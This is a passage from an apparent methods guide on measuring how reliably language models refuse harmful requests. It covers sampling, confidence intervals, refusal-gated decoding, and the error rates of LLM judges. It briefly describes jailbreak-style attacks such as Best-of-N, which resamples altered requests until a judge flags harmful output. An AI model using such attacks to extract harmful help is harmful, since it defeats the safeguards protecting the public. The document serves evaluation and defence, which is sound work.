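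The non-refusal rate measured in such a run depends heavily on how the answers are scored. A program that searches for refusal phrases would find hardly any and report a rate near 100%, while a judge that looks for usable harmful instructions should report a rate near zero. Neither rate would measure how well the model refuses. Howard and colleagues therefore take each prompt that the model refused under greedy decoding and sort its samples into refusals, coherent non-refusals, and answers that are broken or impossible to classify.

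They then switched Llama to p-less sampling, a truncation method with no threshold to set, which kept its text coherent at high temperatures. This made the stress test possible, but it means that Llama's results at T = 2 describe the model with p-less sampling. With the default truncation, Llama would produce gibberish at that temperature.

Azizi and colleagues had the same problem with greedy decoding, because their models often wrote broken text when run with fewer loops. The judge sometimes marked this text as harmful help if it stayed on topic and didn't refuse, even though it said nothing useful. The team therefore dropped any answer in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice, as in "the card card".

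Dropping broken answers changes the denominator as well as the count. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with one loop, the judge marked 145 of the 260 answers as harmful help, or 55.8%. Only 98 answers were coherent, and 61 of those were harmful. That is 62.2% of the coherent answers, which is how often the model gives harmful help when it writes coherently. It is also 23.5% of all requests, which is how often someone who sends a harmful request gets coherent help. Both rates are legitimate, but an evaluator who gives only one should say which, and should always report the share of broken answers.

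Automatic filters also make mistakes. One rule in the check by Howard and colleagues flags an answer if more than 10% of its letters fall outside the basic Latin alphabet, so a fluent answer in Russian would count as broken. An evaluator should first run the filter on ordinary low-temperature answers. Azizi and colleagues did this with full-depth answers, and their filter kept 92% to 100% of them. Reading some rejected answers also helps, particularly if the model sometimes switches language.

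### Keeping greedy refusals while sampling the rest

A developer can also narrow the gap between a greedy test and a sampled product by changing how the product generates answers. In refusal-gated decoding, a method from Howard and colleagues, the system starts each answer greedily and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. For example, an answer that starts with "I" could still become "I cannot", so the system continues greedily. If the text becomes "I can help", it no longer matches anything on the list, so the system discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt. If the greedy answer still matches a refusal opening when it ends or reaches the length limit, the user receives that refusal.

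The list combines common refusal phrases with openings learned separately for each model. To learn them, Howard and colleagues generated answers to 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, used a judge to find the refusals that the common phrases missed, and looked for openings that these refusals shared. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the answers that began with it were refusals.

At T = 2, the method raised the average share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts that the models answered under greedy decoding. For those prompts, the method does not change the distribution of answers, because the system discards the greedy start before sampling.

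The delay is small because most greedy starts end quickly. When the model was not going to refuse, the system generated 1.4 to 3.1 extra tokens on average, and the median response time rose by 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating the whole greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the response time. These tests capped answers at 128 tokens, so the relative delay should be smaller for longer answers. A variant that also uses the model's internal state to predict a refusal cut the delay to at most 0.5%.

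Suppose the method recognises every greedy refusal. It then sets the non-refusal probability p to zero for each prompt the model refuses greedily and leaves every other p unchanged. For the earlier Model A, which had p = 0.1 on 15 prompts and p = 0.9 on five, the mean non-refusal rate would fall from 6% to 4.5%, and the any-of-10 rate from 14.8% to 5%. The method helps most against users who keep retrying, because they get the same refusal every time.

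For Qwen2.5-7B, the method missed 20.3% of the greedy refusals and sampled those answers instead. Four-fifths of these samples were still refusals, so only 4.3% of greedy refusals were replaced by answers that did not refuse. The missed refusals mostly began by changing the subject, criticising the request or declining in unusual words. In 23 of the 715 misses across the seven models, the start of the greedy answer differed from the one in the original test because of the variation at temperature zero described above.

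Refusal-gated decoding also gives no protection when the greedy answer is harmful. With it, Llama-3.1-8B still refused only 75.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests at T = 2, compared with 71.9% under ordinary sampling. More forceful methods can make a model refuse more harmful requests, but it may then answer fewer harmless ones. SafeDecoding steers the first two tokens towards those preferred by a second, safety-trained model. On JailbreakBench, Llama refused 99.7% of harmful requests with SafeDecoding and 92.3% with refusal-gated decoding. But it answered only 33.9% of harmless requests with SafeDecoding, compared with 86.4% with refusal-gated decoding.

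Refusal-gated decoding has a milder form of the same drawback, since it also refuses every harmless prompt that greedy decoding refuses. Across the models and datasets, it reduced the share of harmless requests answered by 0.24 to 8.1 points, with the largest drop being the one described earlier for Gemma-4-E4B. Retrying also no longer helps with the prompts that greedy decoding refuses. In the earlier example of 100 harmless prompts, the model refuses 15 one time in ten and five nine times in ten. Refusal-gated decoding would raise the mean refusal rate only from 6% to 6.5%, but it would raise the share of prompts refused ten times in a row from 1.7% to 5%. A developer should therefore reduce the number of harmless prompts refused under greedy decoding before adopting the method.

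## Choosing how many prompts and how many samples

With the decoding settings fixed, each prompt has a definite non-refusal probability p, which the evaluator must estimate from a limited number of answers. The evaluator can collect more answers by repeating existing prompts, which improves the estimate of p for each of them, or by adding new prompts, which does more to improve the estimate of the average across prompts.

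### What repeated answers show about one prompt

If c of n independent answers to a prompt are non-refusals, the estimate of p, the probability of a non-refusal, is c/n. This estimate is typically off by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.1 and 20 answers, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points, and there is a 12% chance that all 20 answers are refusals.

When non-refusals are rare, an exact interval, usually the Clopper–Pearson interval, is safer than adding and subtracting standard errors. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the value of p at which c or fewer non-refusals would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the value at which c or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Two non-refusals in 20 answers give an interval from 1.2% to 31.7%.

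If every answer is a refusal, the lower limit is zero, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% on the upper limit and solve (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Twenty refusals in 20 answers are still consistent with a p of up to about 14%. Scholten and colleagues use this kind of one-sided bound for the requests in JailbreakBench. If none of the 1,024 answers they drew for a single request were toxic, the bound would be 0.3%.

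| Answers, all refusals | Highest p allowed at 95% confidence | Chance of seeing a non-refusal if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 3 | 63% | 3% |
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 299 | 1% | 95% |

The last column helps evaluators plan how many answers to collect. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one non-refusal, they need 29 answers if p is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes the same inverse relationship between the rate and the number of answers needed, and estimates that directly measuring failure rates near one in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of answers.

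All these figures assume independent answers. Broadwater warns that answers from a deployed service may be correlated, for instance through conditions on the server, which would make the intervals too narrow. An evaluator who controls the random seed should at least use a different one for each answer.

### Averaging over a benchmark

The mean non-refusal rate has a second source of error, because another evaluator could have chosen other prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the error from the choice of questions data noise and the error from randomness in the answers prediction noise. For N prompts with n answers each, the variance of the estimated mean is the sum of the two:

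$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{M}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{N\,n}$$

Var(p) measures how much the refusal probability p differs between prompts, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single answer. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the error from the second, while adding prompts reduces the error from both.

In the 100-prompt example of Model A, Var(p) is 0.0384 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.018. One answer per prompt gives a standard error of √(0.0564/100), or about 2.4 percentage points. Twenty answers per prompt reduce it only to 2.0 points. If the evaluator instead collects one answer to each of 2,000 different prompts from the same population, the total number of answers is the same, but the standard error is 0.5 points.

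Repeated sampling helps so little because Model A refuses most prompts every time and answers a few nearly every time. Even an unlimited number of answers per prompt would remove only 32% of the variance. In Miller's example, where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and an unlimited number would remove two-thirds.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wilson interval, which never extends below zero, for tests with one answer per prompt. Six non-refusals on 100 prompts give an interval from 2.8% to 12.5%, so a benchmark of this size gives only a rough estimate of the mean non-refusal rate.

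An evaluator who cares only about the 100 prompts on the list can drop the first term of the formula. The standard error then falls from 1.3 points with one answer per prompt to 0.3 with twenty. This calculation would suit a developer checking whether an update changed the model's behaviour on a fixed set of requests. Anyone publishing an error bar should say whether it applies only to the prompts tested or to a wider set of prompts.

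Greedy decoding removes nearly all the prediction noise, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. For Model A, greedy decoding rounds each p to 0 or 1, which raises the variance between prompts from 0.0384 to 0.0475. The standard error is 2.2 points, only slightly better than the 2.4 points for one random answer per prompt, and the estimate centres on 5% instead of 6%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the temperature, the model and the scoring method are fixed choices, so adding prompts or repeats within one design does not shrink their effect on the result.

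Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* that repetition affects the mean and the prompt-level results differently. They gave 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3N E4B at a temperature of 0.2, once collecting five answers per prompt and once collecting 150 new answers per prompt.

| | Qwen, 5 answers | Qwen, 150 answers | Gemma, 5 answers | Gemma, 150 answers |
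|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Collecting thirty times as many answers per prompt barely changed the average failure rates, but it doubled the number of prompts on which Qwen failed at least once and more than tripled the number for Gemma. In Broadwater's earlier study, Gemma had seemed far safer with three answers per prompt than with a hundred. Here, where failure is defined the same way for both sample sizes, the averages show no such gap. Adding prompts is the better way to improve the estimate of the mean, but repeated sampling is needed to find the prompts that the model refuses only some of the time.

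### Why repeated answers do not count as new prompts

A common mistake is to pool all the answers and treat them as independent. With 2,000 answers from Model A's 100 prompts, the simple formula √(0.06 × 0.94/2,000) gives a standard error of 0.5 points. The correct figure is 2.0, nearly four times as large. Twenty answers to a prompt with p = 0 are all refusals, so the last nineteen give no further information about how the model treats other requests. The 2,000 answers estimate the mean about as precisely as single answers to 144 different prompts would.

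The remedy is to average the labels for each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the N averages. The standard error should also allow for related prompts. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for questions that shared a passage, and 0.44 without that correction. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, cites a threefold difference of this kind as an effect of repeated sampling, but Miller's example involves related questions. The 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts fall into only 314 groups by intent and category, so they too may contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated prompts.

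Comparing two models on the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them prompt by prompt halves the variance of the estimated difference. Miller recommends this method whenever possible.

Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and three versions that they had retrained for safety. They drew eight answers per model to each of 200 prompts and estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. For this, they drew 200 prompts at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result using every model's answers to the prompts drawn. They did this 5,000 times. Their preferred method, ESPG, lowered the rate of unsafe output from 15.4% to 9.9%, a difference of 5.5 points with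 a 95% interval from 3.5 to 7.6.

Two greedy runs of the same models disagreed, which prompted the switch to repeated sampling. In the first run, the original model gave unsafe output on 14 of the 200 prompts, and a version retrained with another method, GRPO, did so on 20. In the second run, the original did so on 20 and the retrained version on 11, so the retrained version now looked much better than the original instead of worse. With eight samples per prompt, the two were almost equal, at 15.4% and 15.3%.

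At most one response in 100 was identical between the greedy runs, which Latif and colleagues attribute to rounding differences at temperature zero. The judge probably did not cause the reversal, since the retrained version's count stayed at 11 when the texts from the second run were judged five more times. The greedy rates were also well below the sampled ones. This gap may reflect unfinished answers as well as sampling, because only 145 of the original model's 200 greedy responses in the second run (72.5%) included a final answer, compared with 97% of its sampled responses.

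### Why three samples are not enough

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. The advice comes from comparing small numbers of runs with the majority label of a larger set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the majority of three runs agreed with the five-run majority somewhat more often than the single runs described earlier:

| Temperature | Agreement of one run | Agreement of three runs |
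|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen pooled all four temperatures and measured agreement with the majority result of 20 runs. Agreement was 92.5% for one run, 95.1% for three, 96.3% for five and 97.8% for ten.

The smaller sets are part of the larger ones, so some of this agreement is automatic. All five runs would agree with their own majority 100% of the time. Apart from ties, the figure for a single run equals the average Safety Stability Index. For example, if four of five labels match, a run picked at random agrees with the majority 80% of the time. Like the index, agreement with the majority measures consistency, not safety.

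The majority label is the wrong target for measuring rare failures. Suppose the model answers a prompt with probability p = 0.1. A majority of runs will be refusals 99% of the time with five runs and 97% of the time with three, so the two majority labels nearly always agree. But all three runs will be refusals 73% of the time, leaving the evaluator no sign that the model ever answers the prompt. With p = 0.01, all three will be refusals 97% of the time, even though their majority label almost always matches the five-run label.

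Three samples are often enough to find out what a model usually does with a prompt. They provide very little information about what it does occasionally, since three refusals in a row are compatible with a chance of up to 63% that the model doesn't refuse on a given sample.

### What more samples cost

Broadwater estimates the cost of a hypothetical test with 225 prompts. Each sample uses about 1,800 tokens, half for the tested model and half for the judge. At the token prices in that study, three samples per prompt cost about $0.06 per model, and 50 samples per prompt cost about $0.95.

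These prices work out to roughly five cents per million tokens. At $10 per million, the same tests would cost about $12 and $200, and a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer would cost much more. But for short answers from a small model, cost is a weak reason to stop at one sample.

New prompts can be more expensive, because someone has to write them and check that they deserve refusal. If adding a prompt costs a and generating and judging one answer costs b, the number of answers per prompt that estimates the mean most precisely for a given budget is

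$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}$$

For Model A, if a new prompt costs 100 times as much as an answer, the best design samples about seven answers per prompt. If a large stock of suitable prompts already exists, adding a prompt costs almost nothing, and the best design uses as many prompts as possible with one answer each.

Broadwater finds that estimated failure rates stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping once they do. This is reasonable for an average over many prompts, but risky for a single one. If a prompt's true failure rate is p = 0.01, there is a 61% chance that 50 samples will all be refusals. The estimated rate would then stay at zero throughout and appear stable.

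### A few samples everywhere, then more where they matter

Because most prompts are either safe or obviously unsafe, an evaluator can sample a few answers to every prompt and then use the remaining samples on selected prompts. Good candidates are prompts with mixed labels and prompts where a single failure would do serious harm. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tested this kind of approach on AI agents, weighting each failure by its impact. With 50 trials, the best adaptive method achieved 86% of what was possible with perfect knowledge of the failures, compared with 25% when trials were spread evenly.

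Prompts with no failures so far are harder to choose between. In Broadwater and Broadwater's data, Qwen had 4,923 such prompts after five answers each. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of prompts to rank these by predicted risk of failure. In the riskiest tenth, 41% of prompts produced at least one failure in 150 new answers, compared with 16% of the whole group. Sampling only that tenth would have found 25% of the prompts that failed in the new answers, using 10% of the answers. A much simpler rule, choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed, worked almost as well.

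For Gemma, the tenth of prompts with the highest predicted risk contained 19% of the prompts with hidden failures. Most prompts with hidden failures were therefore outside the top tenth for both models, so a low predicted risk does not show that a prompt is safe.

Choosing prompts by their first results also distorts those results. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have p = 0.1, and the evaluator selects those with at least two non-refusals in five answers. About 81 prompts qualify, and their average rate in the first round is 42%, although they differ from the others only by luck. New answers to the same prompts bring the average back to about 10%. The evaluator should therefore use the first round only to select prompts, and estimate their p from fresh samples. Broadwater and Broadwater drew a separate set of 150 answers, and 8 of the 84 prompts on which Gemma had failed in the first round produced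 no failures in the second.

Drawing fresh samples only for prompts that produced a non-refusal can still bias the estimate of the benchmark's mean. With five answers per prompt, Model A produces at least one non-refusal on about 11 of the 100 prompts. If each of those 11 then gets 100 new answers, pooling all the answers gives a non-refusal rate of about 34%, which is too high because most of the answers come from those 11 prompts. Averaging by prompt, with fresh estimates for the 11 and zero for the rest, gives about 5.1%. This is too low because some of the other 89 prompts have p = 0.1 but happened to produce only refusals in the first five answers.

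The first round alone gives an unbiased estimate of the mean, since every prompt had five answers. To include the second round, the evaluator can also draw 100 new answers for a random 20 of the other 89 prompts and weight each of those 20 by 89/20. The expected result is then the correct 6%.

An evaluator can also choose the next prompt after every answer instead of working in two rounds. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, keep a probability distribution for each prompt's refusal rate and sample the prompt they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. They tested GPT-4o-mini on the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests at a temperature of 1. The model's greedy refusal rate was above the 95% interval for its average sampled rate, so the greedy score made this commercial model look safer than it was.

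The savings depended on the refusal threshold. When the task was to count prompts with refusal rates above a threshold of 80% or lower, the adaptive method needed 54% to 84% fewer answers than sampling every prompt equally. At a threshold of 95%, it saved nothing noticeable, so adaptive sampling is least helpful for the strictest safety standards. If every refusal rate is equally plausible at the start, 13 straight refusals are enough to be 95% sure that a prompt's rate is above 80%, but it takes 58 to be as sure that the rate is above 95%. At the higher threshold, nearly every prompt needs many answers, so sampling some prompts more than others saves little.

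Adaptive sampling also affects the intervals. Kher and colleagues point out that the usual intervals assume the evaluator fixed the number of samples in advance. If the evaluator instead keeps sampling until a prompt looks safe, a standard Clopper–Pearson interval can miss the true rate more often than the stated 5%. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the size of the second round before it begins, or by using a method designed for continuous checking.

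## Keeping judge errors from counting as model failures

Each extra sample gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses every prompt every time, and the judge mislabels a random 1% of those refusals as non-refusals. With one answer per prompt, the model seems to fail on 1% of prompts. With ten answers, the share of prompts with at least one apparent failure (the any-of-10 rate) is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. With a hundred answers, it is about 63%. The mean non-refusal rate stays at 1% regardless of the number of answers.

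A refusal that the judge labels as a non-refusal is a false flag, and a non-refusal that it labels as a refusal is a miss. If the judge catches a share s of the real non-refusals and falsely flags a share f of the refusals, the chance that it flags an answer to a given prompt is

$$p' = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The any-of-k formula then uses p′ in place of p. Model A, from the earlier example, has a mean of 6% and an any-of-10 rate of 14.8%. With s = 0.85 and f = 0.01, the judge flags 6.04% of its responses. The mean is almost exactly right because the false flags make up for the misses, so an evaluator who validated the judge by checking the mean would find nothing wrong. But the any-of-10 rate rises to 22.1%, because seven or eight of the 80 prompts that the model never answers get at least one false flag.

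False flags matter most when failures are rare. If the model answers a prompt instead of refusing with probability p = 0.001, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, a thousand answers will contain about one real non-refusal and ten false flags.

### Attacks that collect false flags

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judge errors in tests of attacks, using 6,642 hand-labelled answers. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

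That correction is rough. It suits a test with one flagged answer per prompt, but a prompt with several flagged answers is more likely to have at least one real failure. If half of all flags are correct and the errors are independent, three flags on one prompt include at least one real failure 87.5% of the time. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

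Requiring two flags before counting a prompt makes real failures easier to miss. With ten answers per prompt and f = 1%, it cuts the always-refusing model's apparent failure rate from 10% to 0.4%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a prompt with p = 0.1 from 65% to 26%, even with a perfect judge. With a hundred answers, 26% of the always-refused prompts would get two or more false flags, so the required number of flags has to rise with k. Reading the flagged answers is better when there are few enough of them.

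The study found that judges do little better than chance, but it tested them on difficult answers. The researchers hand-labelled only answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these. Using only flagged answers excluded most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest to label. It also means the study cannot show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody hand-labelled the answers it didn't flag.

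### Errors that repeat, and failures the judge misses

False flags accumulate much more slowly if the judge makes the same mistake on the same wording. Suppose a model refuses each prompt in the same words every time, and a deterministic judge wrongly flags the refusal for one prompt in a hundred. The mean, the any-of-10 rate and the any-of-100 rate are then all 1%. Howard and colleagues built some of this consistency into their test by judging an answer only once and reusing the label if the model repeated that answer to the same prompt.

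Most tests probably fall between these two cases. Sampling at a higher temperature produces more varied wordings for the judge to misread, so it can raise the any-of-k rate even if the model refuses just as reliably. In Howard and colleagues' sample of Qwen2.5-7B answers, the share of refusals with unusual openings nearly doubled between T = 1 and T = 2. If failures rise with temperature, evaluators should check whether the extra flagged answers are actually refusals.

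A judge that misses non-refusals makes a model look safer than it is. If the judge catches only half of them, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets at least one flag in ten answers 40% of the time instead of 65%. More samples make up for random misses, since the judge will eventually catch a non-refusal, but they don't help with a kind of failure that the judge never detects.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) gives an extreme case from tests of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch, but it could recognise only about one in five patterns of failure. According to the paper, a judged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. The same problem affects the rule of three. If the judge labels all 299 answers to a prompt "refusal", the upper limit on p is 1% if the judge is perfect, 2% if it catches only half of the non-refusals,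 and unknown if nobody has measured how many it catches.

### How much judges disagree with themselves

Identical answers can be used to test for judge noise, because any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Larsen checked the prompts on which a model gave exactly the same text in all five greedy runs. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and for 9 of 154 with Qwen2.5-7B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 label flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge alone. The number may be higher, since this check excludes every prompt on which the wording varied.

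Across all temperatures, the judge gave different verdicts on 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen answers. A noise level measured on one model can therefore be far off for another, even when the judge's instructions are the same. Larsen had left the judge's temperature at the provider's default of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistent verdicts.

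Two different judges disagreed more often. Larsen also had Llama-3.1-70B label the answers from these two models, and its labels matched Claude's on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. Most answers were refusals, so two judges that assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Llama labelled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance, compared with 8.3% for Claude.

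When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This 9.3-point drop does not measure judge noise. As Larsen notes, the filter can remove borderline answers that reflect real changes in the model's behaviour, and it keeps any error that both judges made. It also leaves fewer answers per prompt, which by itself lowers the flip rate.

Tamba reported in June 2026 that the judge in the software from Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran at its provider's default temperature. Verdicts on items near the boundary between pass and fail changed between identical runs, and for some items they split almost evenly over 20 runs. A company that relies on a single run to decide whether to release a model could reach a different decision if it ran the same test again.

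Greedy decoding reduced these changes, but the verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still varied. Because the items were borderline, the result does not show how often a typical verdict changes. Tamba recommends reporting the judge's disagreement with itself alongside every score.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety judges comparing two answers sometimes change their votes, even at temperature zero. It suggests that some of these changes are harmless because the judge rates the two answers as almost equally safe, and it advises averaging repeated judgements. This is less reassuring for a refusal benchmark, where a borderline answer must still get one label or the other.

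Averaging repeated judgements of the same answer works well against random noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 answers for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), five times each at three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1, but the average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures. If a judge wrongly flags a random 1% of refusals, a majority vote over three judgements would cut that rate to 0.03%. For a model that always refuses, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 answers would fall from 63% to about 3%. Voting does not help when the judge misreads the same answer every time.

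### Different definitions of failure

Even a perfectly consistent judge can produce very different scores under different instructions. Broadwater told the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to accept only explicit refusals of harmful requests, so an answer that changed the subject or suggested an alternative counted as a non-refusal. Under this rule, answering the request for an insulting note to a neighbour with "A friendly chat over the fence usually works better" would be a failure.

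Howard and colleagues wrote a different rule for the people who checked their labels. An answer is a refusal if it declines the central request "explicitly or implicitly", so the remark about the fence would probably count. An answer that attempts the request with warnings, or reports that the request is impossible, is a non-refusal. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers rated answers from 1 to 5 and treated 3 or more as harmful. The remark about the fence would probably get a 2, the rating for an indirect refusal. The labellers rated whether the model tried to comply, so dangerous instructions that would not work in practice could still count as harmful.

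Counting non-refusals as failures, along with harmful answers, raises Gemma's failure rate in Broadwater's test from 5.4% to 19.5%, but GPT-OSS's only from 1.3% to 1.7%. Gemma evidently avoids many harmful requests without saying no, or helps with them only in part. Broadwater's test gives the same non-refusal label to a polite change of subject and to an answer that explains the harmful task using a fictional victim, though the second could be much more useful to someone who wants to carry out the task.

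An evaluator should therefore write the rule before seeing the results and include examples of deflection, partial help and impossible requests. The evaluator should also ask about refusal and harmfulness separately, as Howard and colleagues did with their panel. Readers can then calculate a narrow or a broad failure rate from the same labels, and a dispute about deflections need not affect the count of harmful answers.

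The program that reads the judge's reply needs testing as well. Larsen's program recorded whichever of "REFUSE", "PARTIAL" or "COMPLY" appeared first, in upper or lower case. If a judge wrote "The model did not comply, so REFUSE", the program would record full compliance. Such replies were probably rare, because the judge was instructed to give exactly one category. Broadwater's program would have counted any unreadable verdict as a model failure, but none of the 72,620 judgements was unreadable.

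### Checking the labels by hand

Howard and colleagues compared their panel of three judge models with human labels. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 answers, half of which the panel had classified as refusals and half as non-refusals. They saw only the prompt and the answer. The panel matched their majority label on 45 of the 50, or 90%, with a 95% interval from 78.6% to 95.7%. Pairs of researchers agreed with each other 82% to 90% of the time, so the panel matched the researchers' majority label about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

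All five errors were misses, and the researchers had split two to one on each. Two involved prompts about fictional subjects, one asking for Sherlock Holmes's medical records and the other for the GPS coordinates of Wonderland. The researchers confirmed all 25 of the panel's non-refusals. This is good evidence that most overturned refusals in the study were real, although it is still compatible with an error rate of up to 11%.

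The study's results provide another check on false flags. At T = 1, ten samples overturned only 3.15% of Llama's greedy refusals. If the panel wrongly flagged Llama's refusals at random, it did so at most 0.32% of the time, because a higher rate would by itself have overturned more than 3.15%. False flags could explain the 17% found for Qwen2.5-7B only if the panel made far more errors on Qwen's answers. Larsen's results show that a judge's noise can differ that much between models, but the hand check included ten Qwen2.5 answers and found no false flags.

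Misses can make the overturned share too high as well as too low. If the panel labels a sampled non-refusal as a refusal, it may overlook a real reversal. But if it makes the same mistake on a greedy answer, the prompt is wrongly counted as a greedy refusal. When the panel then correctly labels a sampled non-refusal to that prompt, the model seems to have changed its behaviour even though it answered both times. An evaluator who reports overturned refusals should therefore check the greedy answer by hand as well as the sampled one.

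Adding more judges does not reliably replace this work. WildGuard, one member of Howard and colleagues' panel, matched the human majority on 48 of the 50 answers, more than the whole panel did, though the difference is too small to rank them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, several judges often made the same mistake. When all the other judges had mislabelled an answer, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. The study also cites a finding that an apology at the start of an answer can shift judges' preferences by up to 98%, which is a particular danger when some answers apologise and then comply.

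Checking the flagged answers by hand is usually manageable. If Model A answers each of the 100 prompts ten times, the judge described earlier would flag about 60 of the 1,000 answers, and about 51 of those would be real non-refusals. A second judge can sort the flagged answers first, but a person should confirm at least one non-refusal for each prompt that counts towards the any-of-k rate. False flags then no longer inflate the rate, though it can still be too low if the judge misses non-refusals.

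Misses are harder to find because only about nine would be among the 940 answers labelled as refusals. A random sample of 100 would contain about one on average, and none 38% of the time. Broadwater manually reviewed 100 labels of all kinds but reported no error rate, and recommends a separate check concentrated on the boundary between safe answers and non-refusals. Answers on which two judges disagree are good candidates for this check. The evaluator should also check a random sample of the rest. Because the selected answers will contain an unusually high share of errors, the results from each group should be weighted by the group's size.

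These two checks are enough to correct the mean. Say the judge flags a share r of all answers. If people confirm a share a of the flagged answers, and a share b of the unflagged ones turn out to be misses, the estimate is ra + (1 − r)b. With r = 6%, a = 84% and b = 1%, it is 6.0%. Even a small b matters because it applies to nearly all the answers. If b were 3%, the estimate would be 7.9%.

### Correcting the mean with known error rates

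If the evaluator already knows the judge's error rates, a formula by Rogan and Gladen from 1978 gives the correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same reasoning as the formula for p′. The judge flags a share s of the real non-refusals and a share f of the refusals, so the overall share flagged is r = sM + f(1 − M), where M is the true mean. Solving for M gives

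$$M = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose an evaluator collects one answer to each of 2,000 prompts and the judge flags 8% of the answers as non-refusals. If the judge catches 90% of non-refusals and falsely flags 2% of refusals, the corrected mean is (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 6.8%. The uncorrected figure is too high because there are so many more refusals that false flags outnumber missed non-refusals. With these error rates, the judge overstates the mean when the true value is below about 17% and understates it above that.

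When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on f. If f were 4%, the same 8% would correspond to a true mean of 4.7%. If f were higher than the share flagged, the formula would give a negative number, meaning that false flags alone could explain the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge better than random guessing, so s must be larger than f. When the two are close, small errors in either can change the answer greatly, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that the interval can widen sharply.

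The reported uncertainty should include the hand-labelled answers used to measure s and f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{M}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{(1-M)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{M^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

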